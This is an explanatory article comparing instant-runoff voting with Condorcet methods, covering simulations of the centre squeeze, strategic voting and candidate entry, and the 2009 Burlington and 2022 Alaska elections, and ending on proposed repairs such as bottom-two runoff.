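- **Misjudged positions:** each voter sees each candidate up to 0.14 away from the candidate's true position, which is about one step on the scale.
- **Abstention:** people vote only if a candidate stands within 0.14 of them.
- **Random short ballots:** 34 per cent of voters rank one candidate and 20 per cent rank two, wherever they stand.
- **Short ballots by distance:** voters rank only candidates within 0.26 of them.

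The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter in four-candidate elections, across the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The gap is how much farther the IRV winner is from the median voter than the Condorcet winner is, as a percentage of the Condorcet winner's distance.

| Voter behaviour | Two peaks: Condorcet | Two peaks: IRV | Gap (%) | Three peaks: Condorcet | Three peaks: IRV | Gap (%) |
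|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rankings | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 30 |
| Misjudged positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40 | 0.087 | 0.112 | 29 |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 14 |
| Random short ballots | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 17 |
| Short ballots by distance | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3 | 0.116 | 0.123 | 6 |
| Distance, abstention and misjudgement together | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6 | 0.133 | 0.144 | 8 |

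Placing voters differently accounts for part of the change. With complete rankings, the gap is 41 per cent when the distribution of voters has two peaks and 30 per cent when it has three. Short ballots account for most of the rest. Misjudged positions make almost no difference, even though they change about 55 per cent of ballots.

The distances also give context for the 41 per cent. One step on the seven-step scale is about 0.14, so with complete rankings the IRV winner is on average one step from the median voter, and the Condorcet winner is about 0.7 of a step away.

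### Why short ballots close the gap

The gap closes because Condorcet winners become more extreme, while IRV winners hardly move. In a two-peaked electorate, shortening ballots by distance raises the Condorcet winner's average distance from 0.101 to 0.144, but the IRV winner's only from 0.142 to 0.148.

In a three-candidate example, L stands at −0.35, C at 0 and R at 0.35. Forty per cent of voters are at −0.4, 15 per cent are close to 0 and 45 per cent are at 0.4. If everyone ranks all three, C beats L by 60 to 40 and R by 55 to 45, so a Condorcet rule elects C. IRV eliminates C, who has the fewest first preferences. C's supporters split evenly between L and R, and R beats L by 52.5 to 47.5.

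Now suppose voters rank only candidates within 0.37 of them, the limit that McCune and colleagues use for three candidates. The voters at −0.4 and 0.4 are too far from C to rank C. The ballots of L's supporters therefore no longer include their preference for C over R, and R beats C by 45 to 15. L beats C by 40 to 15, and R still beats L. R is now the Condorcet winner on the ballots as cast, and both rules elect R.

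Short ballots don't change IRV's result in a three-way squeeze because L and R both reach the final round, so their supporters' second choices never count. A Condorcet rule needs those second choices to find the centre candidate. The squeeze still occurs, since 55 per cent of these voters prefer C to R, but the ballots no longer reveal that majority.

The effect is weaker in the three-candidate simulations, where the looser limit lets more voters on the flanks rank a centre candidate. When voters leave distant candidates off their ballots, the gap falls from 16 to 10 per cent with two peaks, but only from 11 to 10 per cent with three. It is therefore mainly in four-candidate elections that the gap nearly disappears.

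### Differences the averages hide

The gap varies considerably between states. In Michigan's two-peaked electorate, it is 41 per cent with complete rankings, disappears with short ballots by distance, and is 8 per cent when all three changes apply together. In Alaska, whose four-candidate system inspired the model, the gap is 36 per cent with complete rankings and still 23 per cent with all three changes. In Alaska's three-peaked electorate, however, the gap falls from 12 per cent to 2 per cent. The result for Alaska, where the comparison matters most, therefore depends heavily on which survey question is used to place the voters.

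The two rules can elect different people even when their winners are, on average, about equally far from the median voter. In Michigan's three-peaked electorate with all three changes, IRV and the Condorcet rule choose different winners in about 35 per cent of elections, although the IRV winner is slightly closer to the median voter on average. IRV elects more middle and somewhat liberal candidates, while the Condorcet rule elects more somewhat conservative ones.

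Two older rules, the Borda count and Bucklin voting, often elect more moderate winners than either IRV or the Condorcet rule. The Borda count gives points for each place on a ballot, and Bucklin voting adds second and then lower choices until someone reaches a majority. In two-peaked electorates with all three changes, the average winner stands 0.163 from the median voter under Bucklin, 0.166 under Borda, 0.173 under the Condorcet rule and 0.183 under IRV. Of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, Bucklin has the most moderate winners in 29, Borda in 21, IRV in one (Vermont) and the Condorcet rule in none.

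### What each side can still claim

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz can still claim that IRV often passes over a candidate whom most voters prefer. The reply found the same pattern when voters rank everyone, under both ways of placing them on the line. Short ballots make IRV's winners slightly more extreme on average.

McCune and colleagues can claim that, if voters keep filling in their ballots as they do now, replacing IRV with a Condorcet rule may achieve much less than it appears to when every voter ranks all the candidates. They chose their limits to match the share of voters who name only one candidate in American ranked-choice elections, which is about a third in contests without a strong favourite. They do not claim that their models are accurate, and they accept that other realistic models might restore the gap between the two rules.

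If voters ranked more candidates under a Condorcet rule, the original model would be closer to reality. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect them to, because voters already leave rankings blank under IRV, where doing so gains them little. They might leave more blank under a Condorcet rule, since ranking a centre candidate second can help that candidate beat their favourite.

The distance limit is also open to question. Under it, a voter at −0.5 facing candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would rank only the nearest, but McCune and colleagues acknowledge that the voter might rank all three out of dislike for the candidate at 0.4. If flank voters often do this, a Condorcet rule can still elect the centre candidate. In the two-peaked electorates, the gap is 3 per cent when voters stop ranking because the remaining candidates are too far away, and 18 per cent when they stop at random.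 McCune and colleagues know of no thorough study of why real voters stop.

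## Do voters and candidates adapt to prevent the squeeze?

Most of the simulations assume that voters rank sincerely and that candidates' positions are random, but real voters and candidates can adapt. In the three-way race at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.78, the left, centre and right candidates (L, C and R) have 35, 29 and 36 per cent of first preferences, and R wins after C is eliminated. If just over 3 per cent of the electorate switched their first preference from L to C, IRV would eliminate L instead and C would win. L's supporters would then avoid R, the candidate they like least.

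### What L's supporters would need to know

Those voters would need to know that C is heading for last place but is close enough to L to catch up. They would also need to know that L would lose the final round to R but C would win it. A poll of first preferences shows only the first of these. Whether L would lose to R is especially hard to judge here, because R beats L by only 51 to 49.

The risk is that L would have won if these voters had not moved to C, in which case they have made their own favourite lose. If L was going to lose anyway, a failed attempt does them no harm. When too few of them move, C still drops out first, and their ballots return to L as long as they ranked L second.

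How sure an L supporter must be that R would beat L before switching to C depends on where that voter stands. Suppose satisfaction falls in proportion to the distance from the winner. A voter at 0.20 loses 0.30 by getting C instead of L, and gains 0.28 by getting C instead of R, so switching to C is worthwhile only if R has more than a 52 per cent chance of beating L. A voter at 0.32 loses only 0.06 and still gains 0.28, so an 18 per cent chance is enough. About 3 per cent of the electorate stands between 0.32 and L's border with C at 0.35, so the L supporters who lose least by switching are enough to save C from elimination.

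R's supporters may have the same worry about L. If L and R each lost 2.1 per cent of the electorate to C, C would have 33.2 per cent, L 32.9 and R 33.9, and L would be eliminated. A close final round therefore gives both sides a reason to help C, though it also makes each voter's decision harder. Organising the move would be difficult, because L's campaign would have to tell its supporters that L can't win.

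### Five candidates in the laboratory

Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, tested how people vote when their pay depends on who wins. They placed five candidates on an axis from 0 to 20: A at 1, B at 6, C at 10, D at 14 and E at 19. Most groups had 21 participants, each with a different position on the axis. Six larger groups had about 63, or three to a position. Participants knew how the positions were distributed. At the end, one election was drawn at random, and each participant earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between their position and the winner's.

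The experiment had 734 participants in 23 groups in Paris, Lille and Montreal. Every group held four elections under plurality and four under a two-round rule, in which the top two candidates go to a second vote unless someone wins a majority in the first. Six of the Paris groups then held four elections under approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like. Another four Paris groups held four elections under IRV, which the researchers called the single transferable vote. The researchers announced the results after each election and did not let participants talk to each other.

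| Rule | Elections | Won by A or E | Won by B | Won by C | Won by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 0 | 31 | 45 | 16 |
| Two-round | 92 | 0 | 23 | 51 | 18 |
| Approval | 24 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 0 |
| IRV | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 5 |

C is the Condorcet winner and won about half of the elections under plurality and the two-round rule, but never won under IRV. Sincere voting explains the IRV result. Of the 21 voters, three have C as their first choice, and two more are equally close to C and a neighbouring candidate. A and E have four votes each, and B and D have four or five. Even if C gets five votes and survives until A and E are eliminated, B and D then have eight each, so C is eliminated next. The other voters split ten to ten between B and D in the final round, and the participant at 10, who is equally far from both, casts the deciding vote.

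Under plurality, participants learned to vote tactically. A model of sincere voting correctly predicted 69 per cent of votes in the first election of a series but only 45 per cent in the fourth, when a model of strategic voting predicted 87 per cent. For IRV, Van der Straeten and colleagues compared each ballot with the participant's true preferences, one pair of candidates at a time. Overall, 91 per cent of pairs were in the sincere order, though the share fell from 96 per cent in the first election to 88 per cent in the last. They concluded that people vote sincerely when tactics are too hard to work out, and knew of no published practical method for voting strategically under IRV with five candidates.

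There may have been more tactical voting than the 91 per cent figure suggests. A ballot with five candidates contains ten pairs, and a voter who moves C from second place to first changes only one of them. The 336 ballots contained 300 insincere pairs, or almost one per ballot. The results are stronger evidence than this figure, because none of the tactics participants tried ever saved C.

Many participants also had little to gain by saving C from elimination. If B and D were equally likely to win the final round, a participant at 7 could expect 16 euros, compared with 17 if C won. For participants at 6 or farther left, and at 14 or farther right, C paid the average of B and D. The incentive was larger for a side that expected to lose. B won the first election in all four IRV groups, so participants at 14 or farther right could have expected to gain 4 euros each by electing C instead. In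 the second election, two of the groups elected D and none elected C.

The two-round elections offer a more direct test. In these elections, too, a participant at 7 could do better by helping C into the final round than by voting for B. Among participants at 4 to 7 and 13 to 16, the strategic vote differed from the sincere one in 91 cases, mostly at 7 and 13, and they cast the strategic vote in only 17. Participants nearer the ends of the axis, whose favourites had no chance, cast it in 32 of 43 such cases. People seem willing to abandon a hopeless favourite but reluctant to abandon a strong one for a safer compromise, as they would have to do to prevent a squeeze.

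The IRV results come from only 84 students and one arrangement of candidates, so they show that this arrangement squeezes C, but not how often squeezes happen elsewhere. In some ways the laboratory made tactics easier than a real election does, because participants knew everyone's positions and two or three votes could change the result. But they could not coordinate and had no parties to advise them. Van der Straeten and colleagues note that parties recommend complete rankings in countries that use this kind of ballot. A party could therefore organise voters to save a centre candidate, which these participants could not do.

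### Why candidates don't all move to the median

When only two candidates can stand, each has a reason to move towards the median voter, because the nearer one wins. If both are at 0.50, neither can gain by moving.

Under plurality, a third candidate can beat two who both stand at the median. With evenly spread voters, a newcomer at 0.49 gets 49.5 per cent, while the two at 0.50 split the rest and lose. IRV eliminates one of those two and transfers the votes to the other, who wins by 50.5 to 49.5. *Policy Polarization and Strategic Candidacy in Elections under the Alternative Vote Rule* (Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak, 2015) points out that a fixed field of candidates can all settle at the median under IRV. The political scientist Gary Cox had shown that three or more candidates cannot do so under plurality.

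But under IRV, candidates can also settle away from the median. Suppose two candidates stand at 0.25 and 0.75. A newcomer anywhere else on the line finishes last. If the left candidate moves to 0.50, that candidate would win a two-way race by 62.5 to 37.5, but a newcomer can now enter at 0.30 and win. In the first count, the newcomer gets 40 per cent, the candidate at 0.75 gets 37.5 per cent and the candidate at 0.50 gets 22.5 per cent. IRV eliminates the candidate at 0.50, and the newcomer wins by 52.5 to 47.5. A candidate who fears that a new rival will enter further from the centre therefore has a reason to stay away from the centre.

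Buisseret and Prato (2022) explain in *Politics Transformed?* that Callander's 2005 model of parties facing possible newcomers has several equilibria, meaning arrangements that no candidate can improve on alone. In some, everyone stands at the median. In others, two parties take different positions, and the threat of a newcomer between them limits how far apart they are.

How candidates choose their positions also matters. *Replicating Electoral Success* (2024) models candidates who copy the positions of past winners. With evenly spread voters and two, three or four candidates per election, these candidates converge on the median even under plurality, where strategic candidates would not all stay there.

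### Who decides to stand

In the model Dellis and colleagues published in 2017, candidates can choose whether to stand but not what position to take, because voters ignore promises and expect each candidate to carry out their own preferred policy. There are potential candidates at the median and at an equal distance on either side of it. Standing has a cost, and potential candidates care only about the resulting policy.

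Under both plurality and IRV, either one candidate stands unopposed or one from the left faces one from the right. A moderate can always stand unopposed, but a flank candidate can do so only if the cost of standing deters the other side. All three never stand together, because the flank candidate with the lower chance of winning (or either, if the chances were equal) would do better to withdraw. Withdrawing saves the cost and makes the moderate certain to win, which the flank candidate prefers to risking a win for the opposite side.

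No squeeze occurs in this model because a moderate who expects to lose stays out, leaving voters to choose between left and right. If real candidates behave this way, counting squeezes in election records will understate how much instant-runoff voting hurts centre candidates.

IRV can still make it easier for a moderate to stand. Suppose a three-way race would give the left 40 per cent, the moderate 32 and the right 28. The moderate would lose under plurality, so stays out. Under IRV, the right would be eliminated first and the moderate would win, so the moderate has a reason to enter. Dellis and colleagues prove that IRV never supports more polarisation than plurality in this model, and sometimes supports less.

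The advantage disappears when the distribution of voters is symmetric. The two flank candidates then have equal shares, so a moderate who isn't last must be first, and both rules give the same result. With evenly spread voters and low costs, the moderate stays out under either rule if the flank candidates stand between 1/6 and 5/6 on the line.

The main conclusions also hold with potential candidates at four positions and, under extra conditions, at five. If holding office is worth more than twice the cost of standing, several candidates may share a position under IRV, but the maximum possible polarisation falls.

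Dellis and colleagues also argue that Grofman and Feld's five-candidate counterexample no longer holds once candidates can decide whether to stand. The two outermost candidates in that example have no effect on the IRV result, so if they cared only about policy, they would stay out and avoid the cost of running. But many minor candidates stand to publicise a cause or build a party, and the argument does not apply to them.

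### What two major parties can ignore

Atkinson and Ganz, in *Robust Electoral Competition* (2024), describe two conflicting pressures on major parties under IRV. A candidate should be closer to the median voter than the opponent to win the final round, but needs enough first preferences to reach that round, and in a polarised electorate these come mainly from the party's own side.

A newcomer at the median who is squeezed out does not change who wins, so the major parties can ignore the newcomer. If one party stops competing for the median voter, the other can also move outwards, as long as it stays slightly closer to the median and leaves too little room for a centre candidate. Under a Condorcet rule, a newcomer at the median would beat both major parties. Atkinson and Ganz recommend such a rule because the threat of a newcomer should be enough to keep the parties near the centre.

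They support their concern with data on the US House of Representatives. Between the Congress that began in 2009 and the one that began in 2023, the slope relating a district's ideology to its member's voting record rose from 1.66 to 2.06. Members became more extreme than changes in their districts can explain. However, nearly all of them won under plurality, so the data are weak evidence of how candidates would behave under IRV.

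The argument also has the newcomer standing at the median, which can be a poor position under IRV. Suppose voters are evenly spread, R stands at 0.78 and L has drifted to 0.23. A newcomer at 0.50 gets 27.5 per cent and is eliminated first. A newcomer at 0.31 also gets 27.5 per cent but leaves L with 27 per cent, so L is eliminated and the newcomer beats R by 54.5 to 45.5. The major parties do face a threat from new rivals, but the dangerous ones stand close to them. The winning newcomer is also only slightly more moderate than L.

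This fits a result by Robinette (2023), who trained a neural network to predict a candidate's chance of winning from everyone's positions. According to Ogren's *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023), Robinette found that strategic candidates avoid the exact centre under IRV but converge on it under Condorcet rules. In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, Atkinson and Ganz accept that moderates can make extreme outcomes less common, though not impossible, by choosing their positions strategically.

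IRV does remove one reason for major parties to move outwards. In the 2000 presidential election, the Green candidate Ralph Nader won 97,488 votes in Florida, where the Democrat Al Gore lost to George W. Bush by 537. Under plurality, a Democrat who moves towards the centre risks losing votes on the left to a candidate like Nader. Atkinson and Ganz agree that IRV would return most of those votes to the Democrat and let the major parties compete for the median voter as if they were the only two candidates. The exclusion zone also gives candidates outside it a reason to move inwards, since they cannot win while a rival stands inside.

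### Whether campaigns reach beyond their base

Candidates can also adapt by changing whom they campaign to. Ogren simulated thousands of electorates, sorted the voters by how much they liked one candidate, and made one group like that candidate slightly more or less. If this changed whether the candidate won, the candidate had an incentive to appeal to that group. Under IRV, candidates had an incentive to appeal to a wider range of voters than under plurality, but they still gained far more from appealing to their base than to opponents' supporters. Condorcet rules were among those that spread the incentive most evenly across voters.

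Moving a candidate from third place to second on a ballot helps that candidate only if the voter's favourite drops out first, while moving the candidate from second to first helps straight away and may help again in the final round. The differences between rules grew with more candidates and shrank when voters were strategic.

Buisseret and Prato find that IRV can make a campaign narrower. In their model, a large minority backs one candidate, and the majority is split between a stronger and a weaker one. Each majority candidate chooses whether to appeal to core supporters or undecided moderates, and voters who don't like any candidate enough stay at home. Under plurality, each majority candidate has to overtake the minority's candidate, and appeals to moderates if they outnumber his or her own core supporters. Under IRV, the stronger majority candidate mainly has to finish ahead of the weaker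 one, whose supporters' second preferences may then be enough for the stronger one to win.

The stronger candidate can have less reason to moderate under IRV than under plurality if their base is much larger, partisan loyalties are strong and many voters are unenthusiastic, because the best way to finish ahead may be to get that base to vote. The weaker candidate always has more reason to moderate under IRV than under plurality, because second preferences can make up for a smaller base. The model does not place the three candidates on a left–right line with one in the middle, so its results apply to the general claim that IRV rewards moderation, not to the squeeze itself.

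Evidence from real campaigns is mixed. Ogren cites studies that found a more positive tone in mayoral debates and campaign messages under IRV than under plurality, but notes that candidates can be polite to close rivals while still attacking the other side. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) calculates how much extra support losing candidates would have needed to win elections in New York City and Alaska. In one New York district, a candidate needed 27.0 per cent if all of it went to that candidate, but only 20.3 per cent if a small part went to a rival. In another district, the same tactic reduced the requirement only from 27.9 to 27.4 per cent. The study concludes that candidates in these elections generally do best by seeking support for themselves, much as they would under plurality.

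## Has the centre candidate been squeezed out in real elections?

IRV eliminated a Condorcet winner in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009 and in Alaska in August 2022. Complete ballot records exist for both elections, so researchers have repeated each count and worked out who would have won every one-to-one contest.

### Burlington, 2009

Bob Kiss, the mayor of Burlington and a member of Vermont's left-wing Progressive Party, ran for re-election in 2009 against the Democrat Andy Montroll, the Republican Kurt Wright and the independent Dan Smith. The four together received 99 per cent of first preferences. The first count below is from Calia, Conigliari and colleagues' *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (2023), and the later rounds are from Bristow-Johnson's *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (2023).

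| Candidate | First preferences | Last three | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 2,953 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Kiss | 2,586 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
| Montroll | 2,063 | 2,554 | – |
| Smith | 1,306 | – | – |

Smith was eliminated, along with a Green candidate and write-ins who had 72 votes between them. Montroll gained more from these transfers than Kiss or Wright, but was 427 votes behind Kiss and was eliminated next. Of Montroll's ballots, 1,332 passed to Kiss and 767 to Wright, while 455 ranked neither. Kiss won by 252 votes.

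Head to head, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476, Wright by 4,597 to 3,664 and Smith by 4,570 to 2,997. The voters who preferred Montroll to Kiss included 1,510 supporters of Wright. IRV never counted that preference on their ballots, because Wright stayed in until the final round. Bristow-Johnson calculates that if 371 of them had ranked Montroll first, Wright would have finished third and Montroll would have won.

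Plurality would have done worse than IRV here. It would have elected Wright, who would have lost to both Montroll and Kiss.

Burlington voters repealed IRV in 2010 by 52 to 48 per cent. The vote was partly about Kiss, whose administration was by then involved in a scandal over the city's telecommunications company. The city has since restored IRV and used it again for the 2024 mayoral election.

### Alaska, August 2022

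Alaska held a special election in 2022 for its only US House seat after the sitting congressman died. Four candidates had qualified, but the independent Al Gross withdrew, leaving the Democrat Mary Peltola and the Republicans Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. The table shows the ballots reported in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022), excluding write-ins.

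| First choice | Total | Peltola second | Begich second | Palin second | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | – | 47,407 | 4,645 | 23,747 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 3,652 | 34,049 | – | 21,272 |
| Begich | 53,810 | 15,467 | – | 27,053 | 11,290 |

Begich had the fewest first preferences, with 28.5 per cent, and was eliminated. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head by 87,859 to 79,451, because most Palin supporters who ranked a second candidate chose him. He would also have beaten Palin, by 101,217 to 63,618.

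Only 5,163 votes separated Begich from Palin. If 2,582 of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had swapped the two, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won. Peltola could also have lost by gaining support. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated, and Begich would still have beaten Peltola.

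Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, think Palin's supporters were unusually well placed to vote tactically, since they could probably have foreseen that she would lose to Peltola. Her supporters had a second chance in November, when the same three candidates stood again with a fourth who won under 2 per cent. Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich, so few of her supporters seem to have switched. This time Begich would have lost even if they had, because Peltola had gained enough support to beat either Republican head to head.

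### How well the two races fit a line

In Alaska, only 4.4 per cent of ballots ranked Begich, the centre candidate, last, an order that conflicts with a left–right line. But among voters who named a second choice, 10 per cent of Palin's supporters and 9 per cent of Peltola's chose someone other than Begich.

Burlington fits a left–right line less well, because about 10 per cent of voters ranked Montroll, the centre candidate, below both Kiss and Wright. Among voters who ranked at least two of these three, 15 per cent of Kiss's supporters ranked Wright ahead of Montroll, and 25 per cent of Wright's supporters ranked Kiss ahead of him.

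Smith is even harder to place. On a line, an eliminated candidate's votes can go to at most two others, but all three remaining candidates gained votes when Smith was eliminated. Wright gained the fewest, 341. Even if 72 of those came from supporters of the Green candidate and the write-ins, at least a fifth of Smith's supporters voted in a way that doesn't fit a single line, wherever Smith is placed on it.

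Incomplete ballots leave only a little doubt about who the Condorcet winner was. In Alaska, 21,272 Palin supporters expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola. Peltola would have needed about 70 per cent of them to overtake Begich, but Palin supporters who expressed a preference favoured Begich by nine to one. In Burlington, Kiss would have needed 73 per cent of the Wright supporters who ranked neither him nor Montroll in order to overtake Montroll, but those who ranked at least one of them favoured Montroll by three to one.

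Alaska's November election fits the left–right line less well than the August one. Peltola again fell short of a majority of first preferences. If all the voters who ranked someone else first had ranked every candidate in left–right order, they would have preferred Begich to her, making him the Condorcet winner. Some of them must have ranked neither Begich nor Peltola after Palin, or ranked Peltola higher than the line predicts.

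### How often it happens

Graham-Squire and McCune collected ballots from 182 American elections held between 2004 and 2022 in which nobody won a majority of first preferences. One, for a Minneapolis council seat in 2021, had no Condorcet winner. Of the other 181, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in only two (1.1 per cent), those in Burlington and Alaska. They estimate that at least 100 more elections had a majority winner in the first round, and including those would lower the rate.

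There is at least one more American case. In their 2026 study, McCune and Wilson identify a centre squeeze in a 2021 election for several council seats in Moab, Utah. Their data cover 401 American elections, 27 of them held by the American Psychological Association.

Calia and colleagues found a slightly higher rate in 452 single-seat political elections, including some from outside the United States. IRV elected someone other than the Condorcet winner in 1.6 per cent of the elections that had one, or about seven. In 430 sets of ballots from single-seat elections, an average of 42 per cent of voters ranked only one candidate. Calia and colleagues suspect this helps explain why voting rules agree so often, since every rule gives the same result if nobody ranks a second candidate.

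The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers the largest collection so far, about 4,000 real elections, roughly half of them political. It also found that IRV and Condorcet rules produced the same winner in an overwhelming majority of elections, and concluded that choosing between them would make little practical difference.

McCune and Wilson also ask how often IRV elects the weakest of the last three candidates. Their measures of weakness include the Borda score, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and the number of last places. On incomplete ballots, they fill in the missing rankings in the proportions found among other voters with the same first choice.

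| Elections | Winner had the lowest Borda score | Winner had the most last places |
|---|---|---|
| United States (401) | 1 (0.25%) | 11 (2.7%) |
| Australia (325) | 1 (0.3%) | 19 (5.8%) |

In their simulations on a line with complete rankings, the winner had the lowest Borda score in 1.7 per cent of elections when voters clustered around one central peak, and in 8.9 per cent when they clustered around two well-separated peaks. Both figures from real elections are much lower. On a line with complete rankings, IRV never elects the candidate with the most last places, so the 30 elections in the last-place column cannot fit a line, at least once gaps in the rankings are filled in.

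These figures don't measure how often the centre candidate is squeezed out, because a squeeze usually elects the second-best of the three candidates. On the ballots voters actually cast, IRV elected the weakest of the three, by any of McCune and Wilson's measures, in only two American elections, in Moab and Minneapolis.

### Australia

The Australian ballot data that researchers have studied come mainly from local elections in New South Wales. McCune and Wilson found one centre squeeze in 325 Australian elections, in the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill. They looked closely only at elections with a weak winner, so there may be others. Foley and Maskin cite a count of 155 New South Wales elections between 2015 and 2023 in which nobody had a first-round majority, and all but one of these had a Condorcet winner.

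Some federal seats also look vulnerable to a squeeze. In Brisbane and Griffith, where Labor stands between the Greens on its left and the Liberal National Party on its right, the Greens won in 2022 after Labor finished third. Labor may have been the Condorcet winner in either seat, but this depends on how many Liberal National voters ranked Labor above the Greens. The official count did not include those preferences because the Liberal National candidate was in the final round.

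In Griffith in 2025, the Liberal National candidate finished third instead, and Labor beat the Greens in the final round. This makes it more plausible that the centre candidate was squeezed out in 2022, but does not prove it, since voters may have changed their minds in three years.

### What a low rate can hide

A squeeze needs three strong candidates, and many elections have only one or two. Including those elections is reasonable when estimating how often IRV fails overall, but the resulting rate is a poor estimate of the risk in a close three-way race. Calia and colleagues found that voting rules disagree more often as an election gets closer to a tie.

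In each of the following five elections, the third-placed candidate had more than a quarter of the vote when three candidates remained. The figures come from ballot tables published by Graham-Squire and McCune and, for Burlington, by Bristow-Johnson.

| Election | Shares of the last three (%) | Condorcet winner's place | Did IRV elect the Condorcet winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County executive, Washington, 2008 | 41.2, 32.0, 26.9 | Second | Yes |
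| Burlington mayor, 2009 | 37.3, 33.8, 28.9 | Third | No |
| San Francisco supervisor, District 7, 2020 | 38.5, 31.8, 29.6 | Second | Yes |
| Minneapolis council, Ward 2, 2021 | 36.3, 32.3, 31.4 | None | – |
| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | 40.2, 31.3, 28.5 | Third | No |

IRV rejected the Condorcet winner in two of the five elections. This share is not an estimate of the true rate, because Graham-Squire and McCune chose these elections for having some kind of anomaly. The rate among close races depends heavily on how many there were. If 20 of the 181 elections had been this close, two squeezes would be a rate of one in ten.

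Even the overall rate is uncertain, since it rests on two cases. If the 181 elections were a random sample, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 4 per cent. That is well below the rate in the simulations described earlier. In those, 8.5 to 14.9 per cent of three-candidate elections without a majority ended in a squeeze, even counting only those where the centre candidate had more than a quarter of the vote.

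Part of the gap may be due to centrists who never stand. Foley and Maskin cite Rob Portman, a traditional Republican senator from Ohio who retired in 2022. They guess that if Portman had run as an independent, first preferences would have been 46 per cent for the Republican JD Vance, 38 for the Democrat Tim Ryan and 16 for Portman. IRV would have eliminated Portman first and elected Vance, even though Portman would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40 head to head.

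Foley and Maskin call these figures an educated guess, and Ohio does not use IRV. But the example shows why election records could understate the problem, since they leave out centrists who don't run because they expect to lose.

### Should the centre candidate have won?

McCune and Wilson point out that with three candidates, IRV and a Condorcet rule disagree only when the Condorcet winner has the fewest first preferences. A Condorcet winner in first or second place at the first count reaches the final round and wins it.

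Foley and Maskin argue that the centre candidate should win when a majority prefers them to the actual winner. They also object to a candidate who could not have won changing the result. Voters in Alaska preferred Begich to Peltola, but Peltola won because Palin, who would have lost to either of them, also ran. In Burlington, 4,064 people preferred Montroll to Kiss and 3,476 preferred Kiss to Montroll, yet Kiss became mayor. Bristow-Johnson argues that votes were therefore unequal, because those of the smaller group must have counted for more.

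Bristow-Johnson's principle is that if more voters prefer A to B than B to A, B should not win. No voting rule can always follow it. In the Minneapolis election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon head to head, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab, so whoever won, a majority preferred someone else. Such elections are rare. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, knows of only two among more than 300 American elections with at least three candidates.

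Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023) give the most developed defence of IRV in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*. Two of the four work for FairVote, which campaigns for IRV. All four accept that majorities should decide between two candidates, but not that every voter should have a say in every pairing. In their view, voters should have no say between two candidates if they prefer a third who is still in the running when the first of the two is eliminated.

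In Alaska, this rule leaves Palin's supporters out of the count between Peltola and Begich, which Peltola wins by 75,799 to 53,810. It also leaves Peltola's supporters out of the count between the two Republicans, which Palin wins by 58,973 to 53,810. The rule includes Begich's supporters in the count between Peltola and Palin, because Begich has already been eliminated. Hyman and colleagues prove that IRV is the only voting rule that always respects majorities counted in this way.

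The proof does not show that this is the right way to count them. Whether a candidate is still in the running depends on IRV's own order of elimination, so the principle amounts to restating IRV. Hyman and colleagues defend it by appealing to freedom of association. They argue that Democrats have no vote in a Republican primary, so they should not help choose between two Republicans. Likewise, they argue, voters who opposed Donald Trump should be able to choose a candidate without interference from his supporters.

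But this defence excludes Peltola's supporters on the basis of party and Palin's on the basis of their view of Trump. If party were the test for both, Palin's supporters would count in the contest between Peltola and Begich, a fellow Republican, and Begich would win it. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments need information about the electorate that ballots do not contain, and claim only that IRV may be preferable in some elections.

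McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often accept a winner who came last at the first count. Peltola led on first preferences, so Graham-Squire and McCune expect that her supporters would have protested if Begich had won. Burlington's repeal of instant-runoff voting suggests that electing someone other than the centre candidate can cause resentment too.

Politicians who attacked the Alaska result mostly made a different complaint. Senator Tom Cotton objected that a Democrat had won although 60 per cent of voters had put a Republican first. Sightline Institute (2026), a think tank that supports the Alaskan system, answers that Peltola had more support overall than Palin. The ballots confirm this, since only half of Begich's supporters ranked Palin second. But this doesn't show that Peltola should have beaten Begich, whom more voters preferred to her.

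Ranked ballots also do not record how strongly people felt. A voter who ranked Begich second might have liked him almost as much as their favourite, or only disliked him less than the third candidate. Clelland (2026), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, estimated the outcome under two rules that do not use rankings. Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, though this is far from certain. Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score each candidate and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff.

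### Two proposed repairs

Both rules below use the same ranked ballots as IRV and always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. The Coombs rule guarantees this only when voters and candidates lie on a line and every voter ranks all the candidates.

Bottom-two runoff changes only the elimination step. In each round, the two candidates with the fewest votes are compared head to head, using every ballot that ranks either of them, and the loser is eliminated. A Condorcet winner cannot lose such a contest. With three candidates left in Burlington, Montroll would have beaten Kiss and then Wright. In Alaska, Begich would have beaten Palin and then Peltola. Bristow-Johnson, who credits Rob LeGrand with the idea, has drafted legal text for it.

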